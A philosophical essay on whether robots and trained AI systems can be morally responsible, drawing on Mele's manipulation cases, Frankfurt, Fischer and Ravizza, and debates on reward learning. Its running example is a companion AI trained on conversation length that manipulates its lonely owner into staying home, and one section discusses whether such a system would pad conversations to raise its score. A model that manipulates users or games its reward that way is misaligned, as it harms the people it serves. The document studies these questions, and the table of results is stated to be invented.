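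Sparrow took seriously the idea that a sophisticated machine might have states that function like desires, which people could frustrate by docking its wages, locking it up, sending electric shocks to its damage sensors or destroying it. But he argued that none of this would be punishment unless the machine really suffered. It would not satisfy a grieving relative to learn that the robot was "suffering" because its gears needed oil or because it couldn't go online to play chess. For the treatment to count as punishment, we would also have to feel, if the machine turned out to be innocent, that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation.

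Sparrow requires a machine both to feel and to express its suffering in ways that establish it as morally real. He did not claim to prove that no machine could do this, though he believed that none would. Any that did would be a full "moral person". An army would then have to mourn its robots as it mourns its soldiers, which would defeat the purpose of using them.

If the hotel's manager switched off the automated receptionist for a week, no one would think that justice had been done. Engineers who train an artificial companion with rewards can also give it negative scores when it discourages its user from going out. They sometimes call this punishment, but Sparrow would not count it as real punishment either.

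The weak point in his argument is the assumption about suffering. Punishment also deters and reforms, and the makers can reform the companion by retraining it, though they cannot make it suffer for what it did. The argument therefore counts against holding a machine accountable in the sense that includes deserving to suffer, but not against attributability or answerability, neither of which depends on punishment.

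*Robots to Blame?* argues that blaming a social robot fails to meet the rational constraints on blame and on related attitudes such as resentment and forgiveness, and that blaming one is itself morally wrong.

### Does a person without empathy escape blame?

Suppose the hotel replaces the robot with a psychopathic human clerk. The clerk knows that a room is empty and that the man has nowhere to go, but tells him the hotel is full and feels no sympathy or guilt, then or later. If we can fittingly blame this clerk, a lack of moral emotions cannot exempt the robot from blame.

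Neil Levy argues that psychopaths are not full moral agents, because they do not respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and are not responsible for being the way they are. Véliz agrees, and holds that the clerk can report that other people think such a lie is wrong but has no moral convictions of his own. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate pain better tend to be more callous, and suggests that insensitivity to one's own pain may contribute to insensitivity to other people's. The correlation fits her view that morality depends on sentience, but it doesn't show whether either trait causes the other.

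Semler suggests instead that psychopaths may just be bad moral agents. The clerk might understand that the lie is wrong and tell it anyway. Even if he is exempt from responsibility, his lack of sympathy may not be the reason, since psychopaths also have many problems governing themselves rationally.

Semler was responding to Elisa Aaltola, who distinguishes cognitive empathy, representing what someone else feels, from affective empathy, feeling it too. She holds that psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, while autistic people have the opposite pattern. Because autistic people are moral agents, she concludes that moral agency needs affective empathy. In *Artificial companions*, Coeckelbergh (2010) similarly distinguished empathy as cognition from empathy as feeling. The companion could have cognitive empathy at most. It might represent its owner's hesitation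 about the trip very accurately and use that hesitation to keep her at home, the kind of manipulation people fear from a psychopath.

The comparison with psychopaths supports machine responsibility less than it may seem to, because psychopaths are sentient. If the clerk is to blame, that counts against Rodogno's requirement of moral feelings but not against Véliz's more basic requirement of sentience, since the clerk can feel pain and pleasure. If he is exempt, a machine that feels nothing at all presumably is too. Véliz can accept either result, because she claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency and allows that moral emotions may be necessary as well.

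Shoemaker's division of responsibility into three senses may explain why people are inclined both to hold the clerk responsible and to excuse him. His lie expresses his indifference to other people, so it is attributable to him. Whether he is also accountable depends on whether anyone can reasonably demand that he give weight to something he may be unable to appreciate.

### Emotional appearances

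In *Moral appearances*, Coeckelbergh (2010) agreed with sceptics that current robots lack the consciousness, mental states and feelings that emotions are usually thought to require, and added that it is unclear how anyone could establish that a robot had them. He thought robots that only followed rules would be "psychopathic" and dangerous. But he argued that people might one day build "quasi-moral" robots, which learn to create the appearance of having emotions and being fully moral. He found this less troubling than it sounds, since human morality relies on such appearances too.

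The woman has no direct access to her sister's feelings. After a quarrel, she judges whether her sister is sorry by her sister's face, voice and later behavior. If the companion said it regretted keeping her at home and then encouraged her to go out, she would have much the same kind of evidence. On this view, a machine that expresses emotion convincingly and at the right moments may have everything people require of one another.

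But people usually treat appearances as evidence of feeling. Someone who accepts an apology and then learns it was an act often withdraws her forgiveness, because she saw the apology as a sign of regret. The evidence is also weaker for a machine. The sister has a body and brain like the woman's own, and Véliz stresses how much human feeling involves bodily responses such as a racing heart or sweating. The companion's makers rewarded replies that suited a warm friend, which would explain its words of regret whether or not it felt any.

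In *Artificial consciousness and artificial ethics*, Torrance defends a "realist" position, which holds that whether a being can consciously feel satisfaction or suffering is an objective fact. He is mainly concerned with whether people can wrong a machine, but the same reasoning applies to responsibility if responsibility requires feeling. On a realist view, a community could agree to treat the companion as remorseful and be mistaken.

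Coeckelbergh's doubt about evidence is still a problem for the sceptics. If no one can establish that a robot has feelings, it is hard to see how anyone could establish that it lacks them. Véliz admits that she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she says the same is true of rocks, and that the burden of proof is on those who think algorithms are sentient.

### Can engineers build what is missing?

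Hakli and Mäkelä point out that when philosophers name a capacity that current robots lack, roboticists can promise to build it into the next generation. Roboticists have made this claim about virtually every capacity that philosophers have proposed, even pain. Nyholm and colleagues cite, for example, Minoru Asada's 2019 paper *Artificial pain may induce empathy, morality, and ethics in the conscious mind of robots*.

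The promise is credible for some of these capacities. Engineers have already built machines that detect and express emotions. They also know roughly how to build a state that works like fear, because they can describe what fear does and test whether a state in the robot does the same. They have no comparable test for feeling. Sceptics answer that building the function does not necessarily produce the experience, as the idea of philosophical zombies illustrates.

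The computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that advanced AI systems would develop "basic drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources. Véliz replied that human drives work through felt urges, and that calling an algorithm "driven" is only a manner of speaking. She argued that greater intelligence would not change this, since almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal.

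Other sceptics think that feeling depends on what a thing is made of. Danaher (2019), in *Should we create artificial moral agents?*, discusses Amanda Sharkey's argument that moral agency depends on emotions such as empathy, shame and resentment, which in turn require a biological basis. Danaher thinks the biology is something of a distraction, because the main claim is that moral agency requires emotions. But without the claim about biology, Sharkey's argument would not rule out engineers one day building a silicon robot that feels shame.

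Functionalists hold that being in pain is being in a state with a certain function, so they would say that a robot with a state that fully performed that function would be in pain. No test of behaviour could settle this dispute, because a robot that felt pain would behave the same way as one that had the same functions but felt nothing. The sceptics are right that a working model of fear would not prove that a robot was afraid, but this lack of proof does not show that the robot wasn't afraid.

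### Moral agency without consciousness

Semler challenges the premise that responsibility requires consciousness or feeling, whereas the engineers' reply challenges the premise that robots lack them. She imagines a team with very advanced technology that sets out to build a robotic moral agent but has no way of giving it phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. She accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, which means that information is available to systems such as memory and reasoning, but a zombie with no felt experience would have that too.

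She then takes four capacities that moral agency plausibly requires and argues that the robot could have each of them.

The robot would have to act intentionally, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone who takes her passport to Zurich relies on the belief that Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it feels like to believe this. Someone who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard need not feel anything either.

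The robot would also need moral concepts. Semler grants that a being that had never felt pain would lack part of the concept of pain. But it could know that those in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad and how pain affects what people do. People use much the same third-person knowledge when someone else is in pain, and she thinks this knowledge would be enough to let the robot know its obligations.

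To respond to moral reasons, a robot would have to notice morally relevant facts, count them for or against an action and change its decision accordingly. Suppose taking the quicker route home would injure a bystander. The robot would have to register the danger, treat it as a reason to take the longer route, and then do so. It should also be prepared to take the quicker route if no one were in the way.

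Finally, to have moral understanding, the robot would have to understand and give explanations of why something is wrong and apply them to similar cases, not just follow rules. Semler thinks none of this requires feeling.

Véliz objects that people can understand others' suffering only if they have felt some pleasure and pain themselves, though not necessarily the same kind. For example, a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler replies that people can understand the moral importance of being a refugee without having been one, and can see why it is wrong to harm an octopus without being able to imagine what it feels. But the people in her examples are conscious, as she acknowledges. The examples show that understanding doesn't require a matching experience, which Véliz already accepts, but leave open whether a being with no experience at all could understand.

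Semler's better argument is that defenders of the consciousness requirement need to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough for understanding, and how having felt pain would help an agent understand morality in general. For example, it is not obvious how having had a toothache would help anyone see what is wrong with betraying a friend. Véliz could answer that feeling is what makes agents care. Semler responds that people sometimes do the right thing because it is right, regardless of how they will feel, and that an agent without consciousness could still want others to be well off. The question remains whether wanting this is enough or an agent must feel something.

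Semler calls her claim partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, but says she has at least shifted the burden of proof. She also accepts that her argument won't convince those who, like Strawson, treat emotions as central to responsibility.

Semler does not count simple chatbots as moral agents, and the receptionist would fail her tests too. The companion is a harder case because it could explain why it is wrong to isolate a lonely person and recognise new examples. But on her account, moral agency depends on whether those considerations ever change what the companion does, and on the evening before the visit they apparently did not.

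Semler and Sparrow also disagree about what would follow if a machine could be responsible. Sparrow thinks people could wrong such a machine and would then owe it compensation. Semler thinks that if only conscious beings can be wronged, there could be moral agents that are not moral patients. A future companion might then have a duty to be honest with its owner, although she would have no duties to it.

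## The argument that designed preferences cannot be a robot's own

Suppose roboticists build a receptionist that is conscious, feels sorry for the man at the desk, knows that misleading him is wrong, and can reflect on whether its own values are good. Hakli and Mäkelä grant all this for the sake of argument and ask whether such a robot would be responsible for what it did. They answer "Not necessarily!", because responsibility also depends on how the robot came by its capacities and values.

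The argument relies on the philosopher Alfred Mele's history-sensitive theory of responsibility. On such a theory, two agents could be psychologically identical when they act, yet only one be responsible, because they came to be that way by different routes. Structural theories deny this. Frankfurt, for example, held that if someone wholeheartedly endorses the desire he acts on, and it fits with the rest of his mind, how he came to have it makes no difference to his responsibility.

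### Ann and Beth

Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought about over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, and ordinary persuasion has failed. He secretly hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, then hires brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase any that compete with it. Beth now works as hard as Ann and loves it. When she reflects critically on her new life, she fully approves of it, just as Ann approves of hers.

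Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Beth's approval of her new values doesn't make them her own, because she is judging them by the standards the brainwashers gave her. Mele also thinks that Beth would be no more responsible for acting on these values if a brain tumour had caused the change, so it doesn't matter that the dean planned it.

Someone who agrees with Frankfurt can reply that Beth has become a different sort of person, though in a terrible way, and that her new choices belong to the person she is now. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents*, tries to make this reply harder to accept with a case in which manipulators overnight give a ruthless killer's values to an exceptionally nice woman who had worked hard to become nice. If she does something dreadful the next morning, it is easy to feel that she is not to blame, though Mele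 admits that some readers will resist that verdict in the end.

### Attitudes an agent cannot shed

A pro-attitude is any attitude, such as a desire, value or preference, that inclines an agent towards something. Mele says that an agent sheds a pro-attitude when she gets rid of it or greatly weakens it. A pro-attitude is practically unsheddable for a given period if her psychological make-up prevents her from voluntarily creating conditions in which she could shed it.

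A pro-attitude is compelled, in Mele's special sense, if the agent cannot shed it and did not arrange to have it. If a smoker pays a hypnotist to give him an unshakeable wish to avoid tobacco, the wish is not compelled, because he arranged to have it. Mele holds that an agent does not authentically possess a compelled pro-attitude. It moves her to act, but it is not her own in the way that autonomy requires.

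Beth had values of her own before she was brainwashed, whereas a newly built robot has no earlier values to override. Mele's definition covers this case too. He imagines a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable pro-attitudes already in place, along with reasons for identifying with them. The devil does not bypass the agent's control over its own mind, because the agent has none while he is making it. Mele still thinks it reasonable to call these attitudes compelled, and he says the same of attitudes engineered in an agent after it comes into existence but before it has any such control.

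### From the devil's creature to the robot

Hakli and Mäkelä think that robots are in much the same position. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A robot needs some basic pro-attitude, such as an objective to maximise, in order to do anything at all.
2. Its makers put that pro-attitude there, and the robot did not arrange for them to do so.
3. The robot cannot shed it.
4. A pro-attitude that an agent did not arrange and cannot shed is compelled, so the agent does not authentically possess it.
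5. An agent is not responsible for actions rooted in pro-attitudes that it does not authentically possess.
6. So the robot is not responsible for actions rooted in its basic pro-attitude.

They use the first step to answer the view that learning makes a robot free. Without some objective, they say, a robot would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. If that objective guides what the robot learns, then its later preferences also come from something it did not choose, even if its behavior surprises its designers.

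In the receptionist's case, the argument barely depends on the part about learning. The robot's preference for members is a rule it did not choose and cannot drop, and the rule would have the same origin even if the robot were conscious and kind. Such a robot might hate turning the man away, which would make it more like a person acting under a compulsion than a clerk who doesn't care.

The third step is harder to defend than it looks. Mele imagines another agent, Athena, who magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, but who can shed any of her pro-attitudes. If such a being is possible, he sees no reason why she could not possess them autonomously. So starting out with a ready-made character does not by itself prevent an agent from owning it. Hakli and Mäkelä began by granting that their robot can reflect critically on its values and adopt those best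 supported by reasons, so it seems rather like Athena. They therefore need to claim that the robot always has some underlying objective it can't revise. They say that such objectives "seem to be practically unsheddable", which may be true of the robots people know how to build, but they do not show that it must be true of every robot.

Mele is now more cautious than this use of his work suggests. Under the condition he defends most firmly, agents are excused if manipulators suddenly reversed a long-standing set of values that the agents had been responsible for. A new robot has no such past. The closest case to a new robot in Mele's paper is a "minuteling", a cloned human body that scientists keep unconscious for years and then give a copy of a normal adult's psychology. It then lives for at most a minute. Mele is agnostic about whether a minuteling is responsible for the first decision it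 makes.

Hakli and Mäkelä have moved the other way. In 2016 they said they aimed to diagnose the common intuition that robots are not moral agents, though some of their sentences were already more definite. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they argued outright that robots, as products of engineering, cannot have the autonomy that moral responsibility requires.

### Two versions of the companion

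Suppose the manufacturer finds that owners go on talking for an average of 5 more minutes when the companion encourages a visit, and 20 when it asks them to stay in. If training gives the companion one point for each of those minutes, it comes to prefer asking the woman to stay in.

After some complaints, the manufacturer adds a bonus of 30 points whenever an owner sees her family. For simplicity, assume that owners always do as the companion suggests. Encouraging the visit now earns 5 + 30 = 35 points, against 20 for asking her to stay, and further training reverses the preference. Any bonus above 15 points would do this, but it would have to be larger for owners who followed the companion's suggestions less often. If only 40% of owners went when encouraged, and none went when asked to stay, the bonus would be worth 12 points on average. Encouraging a visit would then earn 17 points, and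 the companion would keep asking owners to stay.

If both versions were conscious and able to reflect, one might conclude that a tired woman is better off at home with a story, and the other that a sister matters more than a story. Each could endorse its conclusion as sincerely as Beth endorses her work. But on Hakli and Mäkelä's argument, neither preference would be the machine's own, because each comes from a scoring scheme that the companion did not choose and, they assume, cannot give up. It would therefore deserve neither blame for keeping the woman at home nor credit for sending her to her sister.

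Withholding credit from a machine that gives good advice for good reasons is similar to Mele's verdict about a child named Mike. Mike is a little rascal until manipulators replace his values overnight with those of a kind boy, and the next morning he treats a playmate kindly. Mele is strongly disinclined to count Mike as responsible for this kindness, because he would have had no chance of acting that way without the manipulators. Mele does not think implanted values always rule out responsibility.

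### Groups, companies and machines

Hakli and Mäkelä came to robots through an earlier debate about whether a group, such as a company, can be responsible in its own right. A group can hold a view that most of its members reject. Suppose three directors agree to buy a robot receptionist only if it is both affordable and reliable. One thinks it is both, another thinks it is affordable but unreliable, and the third thinks it is reliable but too expensive. Each condition has majority support, so if the board votes on them separately, the company will buy the robot even though only one director thinks it should.

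This gap between a group and its members is one reason some philosophers treat groups as agents. But Hakli and Mäkelä point out that the members made the group that way. The members gave it their own purpose and designed its decision procedure, and it can act only through their intentional actions, such as signing the order for the robot. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that it would be unfair to hold the group morally responsible in its own right, and that ultimate responsibility lies with its members.

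They say the comparison between groups and robots fails because the two are controlled differently. People design both, but a group always depends on its members to act, whereas a robot eventually runs without anyone continuously controlling it. A companion robot, for example, can speak without a director signing anything first. They therefore need Mele's theory, which lets them argue from a robot's past even though nobody is controlling it now.

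Others have suggested that people and machines can form "hybrid agents", in which the machine is partly responsible for what they do together. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* rejects this too, on the grounds that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partially responsible either. On this view, the companion could not share any of the blame with its manufacturer.

Courtenage (2023) also compares machines with groups but assumes that well-organised companies can be responsible. A company can weigh its options, intend to carry one out and know what harm will follow. A machine can apparently do all of this too, but Courtenage argues that this does not show it can be responsible, because designing something is like secretly manipulating it.

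The reply depends on a distinction between limiting what someone can do and interfering with how he chooses. If a schemer secretly limits a man to actions that hurt his neighbour, and the man spreads lies about her because he wants to, he may still be to blame. But if the schemer tampers with his mind so that he cannot conceive of doing anything except hurting her, the man does not choose freely. Courtenage thinks design interferes with choice in this way, because designers need some assurance that a machine will pursue their goal, and they get it by determining what the machine will want.

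Companies also have designs, set out in their articles of association and policies. But a company consists partly of people whose wills its design did not create, and they can bring in new aims based on their own beliefs and desires. Courtenage holds that only total manipulation excuses an agent, so a company remains responsible. A machine's developers and users are not parts of it. Letting the machine rewrite its own code would not make it responsible, since it would judge every change by standards that came from the original design. Adding randomness would not make it responsible either, because the designers chose to include it. On this view, the hotel company and the companion's manufacturer can both be responsible, but the receptionist and the companion cannot.

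Hakli and Mäkelä treat the members' control over a company as a reason not to hold the company itself responsible. Courtenage draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that the members' free will allows the company to be responsible. Readers who distrust the idea of corporate blame can accept Courtenage's claims about machines without accepting the claims about companies.

Courtenage concedes that a design might be weak enough to leave a machine some freedom. The example is a robot whose makers give it only the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, and it has to learn from people how to do this. There may be a threshold beyond which such a robot would be responsible, but Courtenage does not say where it is. The companion is a mixed case because its training score was narrow but left open how it would keep people talking, and its makers did not plan for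 it to discourage visits.

### Starting values in people and robots

People don't choose their starting values either. A child's genes and upbringing give her likes and dislikes before she can judge any of them, and her parents may reward her for being nice to her grandmother much as the manufacturer rewards the companion. Hakli and Mäkelä expect this objection. They reply that whether external causes undermine autonomy depends on how they determine someone's character, and they think programming a robot is closer to brainwashing Beth than to bringing up a child.

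Hakli and Mäkelä say little about what makes designing a robot closer to compulsion than to raising a child. They can't appeal to deliberate shaping, since parents deliberately shape their children too, and Hakli and Mäkelä agree with Mele that compulsion does not have to come from an agent.

Many history-sensitive theorists say instead that manipulation bypasses certain capacities. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* lists these as the capacities to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values. This account explains what went wrong for Beth. But a robot under construction, like a newborn baby, has no such capacities to bypass. Mele made the same point about the devil's creature.

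Michael McKenna has argued that the values small children start with are "just dumb luck", and that how children got these values has no bearing on whether they are slightly responsible when they first act on them. Mele disagrees. He imagines a kind little boy, Mickey, who would first have been responsible for something the next day. That night, manipulators replace his values with a rascal's, and the next day he gleefully does something unkind. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him, partly because Mickey had already learned from the consequences of some of his behaviour, and so had a little control over the values that the manipulators took away.

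This suggests a better answer for Hakli and Mäkelä. Children acquire their values gradually and play a growing part in the process, while a robot that arrives with a finished character had no part in forming it. But learning robots also change their behaviour in response to its consequences, and the companion's training consisted almost entirely of this. Hakli and Mäkelä can reply that an objective the companion never chose governed all that learning. But a child doesn't choose the pleasure, pain and wish for approval that govern much of her learning either.

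The two may still differ in what they can do later. The soldier's son who became a peace activist had not chosen to be capable of unease about killing, but his unease gave him a reason to question what his father had taught him. A companion whose every tendency served a single score would have nothing similar. But engineers could presumably build a robot with many basic attitudes that sometimes conflict, and it might then revise some of them in light of others, as people do. If this difference is what matters, the argument gives good reason to doubt that some machines own their preferences, but not to conclude that no designed machine can. Gudmunsen goes further and argues that designed agents can be responsible on all the mainstream theories of responsibility.

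Mele also argues that if newborn babies are responsible for nothing and some children later become responsible for some of what they do, then it must be possible to be responsible for an act without being responsible for any part of the state of mind that produced it. This helps the robot's defenders, although he suggests that such a person might still not be fully responsible for the act. A new robot's first choices might similarly be its own only to a small degree, and the question would then be whether its later choices could be more fully its own.

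### Whether a reward is something the machine wants

The argument that a learning robot has a compelled pro-attitude depends on treating the reward function, the rule that scores behaviour in training, as something the robot wants. Hakli and Mäkelä justify this by taking the intentional stance towards the robot. But a reward function may describe only what the designers want. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a mathematical study of when rewards can express goals, distinguishes goals that are the agent's own desires from goals that belong to its designer.

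Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a robot trained with rewards need not end up wanting the reward. He imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to bin the rubbish, such as recognising it and reaching for it. The robot was not thinking about the button, so training has not strengthened any thoughts about it. If the robot later learned what the button does, it would have no particular reason to press it. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes without making that their main aim.

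The companion may be similar. A machine that wanted a high score could have said the same things to the woman about Saturday as one that had merely learned to respond to hesitation by reminding her how tired she was and then offering a story. But if leaving the line open after she fell asleep would add an hour to the conversation's recorded length, the machine that wanted a high score would do so, while the other would have no reason to.

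Turner's case rests on reasoning about how training works, not on an experiment, and he limits it to methods that directly strengthen rewarded behaviour without first building a model of the world to plan with. He had not yet analysed systems that, like the companion, start out as language models. One objection, from a reply in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, is that a simple training method can produce a system that plans for reward. Evolution, which cannot plan, produced people who can plan how to win a game of Go.

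If Turner is right about the companion, the first step of the argument needs rewording. The companion's basic pro-attitude would be whatever tendencies its training left behind, rather than a desire for long conversations as such. The companion did not arrange to have those tendencies either, so Hakli and Mäkelä can still say that it does not own them. But they would find it harder to say that it could never shed them. They pictured a single fixed objective beneath everything the machine learns, whereas a trained system might have many tendencies, some of which could weaken others. Whether it could deliberately use one to change another depends on how the particular machine works, not only on the fact that engineers trained it with rewards.

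## The case that a designed agent's choices can be its own

Hakli and Mäkelä compare making a robot with brainwashing Beth, the philosopher whose dean wanted her to work harder. A closer comparison is a case that philosophers of free will have long debated, in which someone else plans an agent's character before the agent exists. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, applies their answers to machines and argues that a designed agent can in principle be responsible on every mainstream theory, although building one would be much harder on some theories than on others. Gudmunsen's earlier doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), held that no existing machine is responsible, including those trained by the usual methods.

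### Agents planned in advance

Alfred Mele, whose theory Hakli and Mäkelä use, imagined a goddess, Diana, who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, so its laws and its state at any moment allow only one future, and she knows enough about both to work out what will happen. She assembles a zygote (a fertilised egg) atom by atom and places it in a woman, Mary. It grows into Ernie, a mentally healthy man with excellent self-control. Thirty years later he thinks carefully about what to do, decides on the act Diana had planned, and does it. If he has any values he can't shed, they play no part in moving him to act.

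Mele's zygote argument runs as follows:

1. Because of the way Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. In a deterministic universe, it makes no significant difference to people's freedom or responsibility whether their zygotes came about in this way or in the usual one.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and moral responsibility.

Philosophers who accept the conclusion are called incompatibilists. Compatibilists think that people could be responsible even in a deterministic universe. Mele does not endorse the conclusion, because he is agnostic about the first step. *Aborting the zygote argument* (2012) distinguishes four readings of the argument and criticises each. The first step matters most for robots. Diana designed Ernie more thoroughly than any engineer could design a machine, yet he has every ability we expect of a responsible adult.

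Derk Pereboom's argument for incompatibilism uses four versions of a story in which Plum murders White. In the first, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes it, manipulators electronically stimulate Plum's brain, causing each of his decisions as he makes it. In the second, they program him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, which eventually leads him to kill White. In the third, strong indoctrination throughout his childhood and youth has the same result. In the fourth, Plum grows up normally in a deterministic world. In all four, he meets the conditions that leading compatibilists consider sufficient for responsibility.

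Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case. He argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in any way that matters. For example, he sees no reason why programming someone forty years before a murder should leave him more responsible than programming him a few seconds before it. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. He thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond Plum's control determined what he did in all four cases.

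The second case is closest to a robot's situation. Diana foresees everything, but Pereboom's neuroscientists, like engineers, give Plum a general bias and rely on it to produce the result they want. Plum can still regulate his behaviour by moral reasons in general, and the desire he acts on is not irresistible. So if the programming excuses him, the reason can't be that he lacks these abilities.

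### Two ways to reply

A compatibilist can insist that Ernie, the designed agent, is responsible, which Michael McKenna calls a hard-line reply. A soft-line reply accepts that Ernie is not responsible and names a condition for responsibility that ordinary people meet and he does not. Someone who takes the hard line has no reason to excuse a robot just because engineers planned its character. On the soft line, the question is whether a robot could meet the condition that Ernie fails.

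The philosopher John Martin Fischer takes the hard-line view that Ernie can be responsible for his act even though Diana designed him to perform it. In *The Zygote Argument remixed* (Fischer, 2011), he imagines instead that Ernie's parents, John and Mary, conceived him by accident when their contraception failed. Thirty years later Ernie performs the same act for the same reasons as in Diana's case. If compatibilism is true in general, the accident surely doesn't affect his responsibility. Fischer then supposes that John and Mary wanted a baby, then that they had detailed hopes for it, and finally that they had sex at that precise moment intending to bring about Ernie's act. He thinks none of these changes affects Ernie's responsibility, and argues that if the parents' intentions are irrelevant, Diana's must be too.

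Fischer admits that one could start with Diana instead and end up with doubts about ordinary people, which he calls a stalemate. But his comparison also omits a difference that may matter for robots. John and Mary's intentions have no effect on which child they get, whereas Diana would have assembled a different zygote if she had wanted a different event. In another of his examples, Diana replaces a robot that implants a zygote in Mary at a clinic, but she implants the same zygote the robot would have. The examples make it plausible that a creator's intentions alone are irrelevant. The creator's control over what the agent will be like could still matter, and a companion's manufacturer has some of that control.

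Mele also expects compatibilists to regard Ernie as free and responsible, which is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä. They reply that what matters is how external causes determine an agent's character. Gudmunsen points out that this doesn't answer Frankfurt or Fischer. Both accept that determined agents can be responsible and think that an agent's choices can be its own even if someone designed it.

### Endorsing one's own desires

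In one respect, Frankfurt's structural theory is the most favorable to robots. He thought that even if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person would be responsible for the choices that followed from it, because "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts."

A robot would still need, besides a desire that moves it to act, a further desire to be moved by that one. The manufacturer might seem able to provide this just by adding a line to the companion's character description saying that it is glad to be a friend who loves long talks. If asked, the companion would then say that it approved of its own wish to keep the woman talking.

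Frankfurt's later work gives reasons to doubt that this would be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an addict who no longer has any desire that opposes her craving, but only because she has given up the struggle. Frankfurt came to require that an agent identify with a desire actively and wholeheartedly. By this standard, the companion would not own its wish for long conversations merely because it had no opposing desire. It might own the wish if it also wanted the woman to stay close to her sister, recognised the conflict, and took a side. For Frankfurt, it wouldn't matter that engineers had planned both wishes and foreseen which side it would take.

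Gary Watson questioned why desires about desires should have special authority, since they are just more desires. He proposed that an agent is free when what motivates it agrees with what it judges to be good. This could lead to a different verdict on the companion. If it sincerely judges that lonely people should see their families, then its advice to stay at home conflicts with its values and is less its own than encouraging the trip would have been. But this assumes that its general remarks about families express judgments, when they may only be what a warm friend would plausibly say.

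David Velleman turned Watson's own question against him, asking why an agent's value judgments should have the authority to determine where it stands. Michael Bratman answers that an agent's long-term policies have this authority because they connect the different periods of its life. A companion that had settled on a policy of asking after the sister every week, and had organised its other plans around it for months, would have something similar. If the manufacturer replaced that policy overnight, Bratman could say that the next day's advice was not the companion's own, because the update had broken the connection with its past. So an agent's history matters to some extent in his theory, unlike in Frankfurt's.

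The receptionist fails every version of this approach. It has one rule about the last room, and no view about whether to follow it.

### Ten versions of a Saturday

Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that an agent has the control that responsibility requires if the process that actually produces its choice responds to reasons well enough and is the agent's own. They call this process the choice's mechanism. In an adult who stops to think, it is ordinary deliberation.

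The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the first condition with the example of Matilda, who is enjoying a dance. She needs money, and would stop waltzing for $1,000 but not for $100. Her mechanism responds to reasons in a way that makes sense if she would also stop for larger sums and for other incentives of similar weight, but not if she would stop for exactly $1,000 and refuse $1,001.

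Fischer and Ravizza distinguish receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, from reactivity, the capacity to act on them. They hold that a responsible agent's receptivity must show an intelligible pattern and include some moral reasons, but they require much less reactivity. If a mechanism would lead the agent to act differently in response to even one good reason, they think this shows a general capacity to react to any reason it recognises. The reactivity requirement has to be weak because people who knowingly do wrong recognise a reason and ignore it. If Matilda heard that her mother had had a serious accident, admitted that she ought to go, and carried on dancing, she would still be responsible.

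In the original conversation about Saturday, the companion advised the woman to stay at home. Suppose researchers repeat that conversation ten times, changing one fact each time, and ask the companion what bears on the decision. They credit it with recognising a reason if it mentions the new fact and can tell whether that fact counts for or against the visit. The results below are invented.

| New fact | Recognises the reason? | Advice |
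|---|---|---|
| The sister is ill and alone | Yes | Go |
| The sister moves abroad next week | Yes | Go |
| It is the sister's birthday | Yes | Stay |
| The woman has promised to come | Yes | Stay |
| The woman has not been out for three weeks | Yes | Stay |
| A doctor has told her to see more people | Yes | Stay |
| The sister will drive her both ways | Yes | Stay |
| Saturday is the anniversary of their mother's death, which she only hints at | No | Stay |
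| There is a storm outside | Yes | Stay |
| The woman has a fever | Yes | Stay |

The companion recognises the reason in nine versions and changes its advice in two. It is right not to change its advice in the versions with the storm and the fever, because those are reasons to stay at home. Of the eight new facts that favour going, it recognises seven but changes its advice for only two.

That could satisfy Fischer and Ravizza. The companion recognises a wide range of reasons, and some of them, such as the promise and the sister's illness, are moral. Its two changes of advice also make sense together, because in both cases the visit could not wait. If it had told her to go when her sister had flu but not pneumonia, it would have been more like someone who stops dancing for exactly $1,000. The five reasons it recognised and ignored make it resemble Matilda when she hears about her mother,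 and don't show that it lacked control.

The receptionist does much worse. Its answer depends only on the number of empty rooms and whether the guest is a member, so a guest's broken leg would not change it.

The companion may not pass so easily, because McKenna questions the claim that one reaction shows a capacity to react to every recognised reason. Fischer and Ravizza discuss a drug addict who resists his craving only when a strong reason gives him extra energy or focus. They say that a different mechanism must be operating in that case, so his resistance doesn't show that his usual mechanism can react. McKenna sees no basis for this, since it seems just as natural to say that the addict has a single mechanism that can react only to strong reasons. The companion's results also fit that description, because it reacted to both urgent reasons for going and to none of the others. On the original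 evening, there was no emergency, and the woman merely thought she might visit her sister. If the companion can react only to emergencies, it may have been unable to react to the reasons it had that evening.

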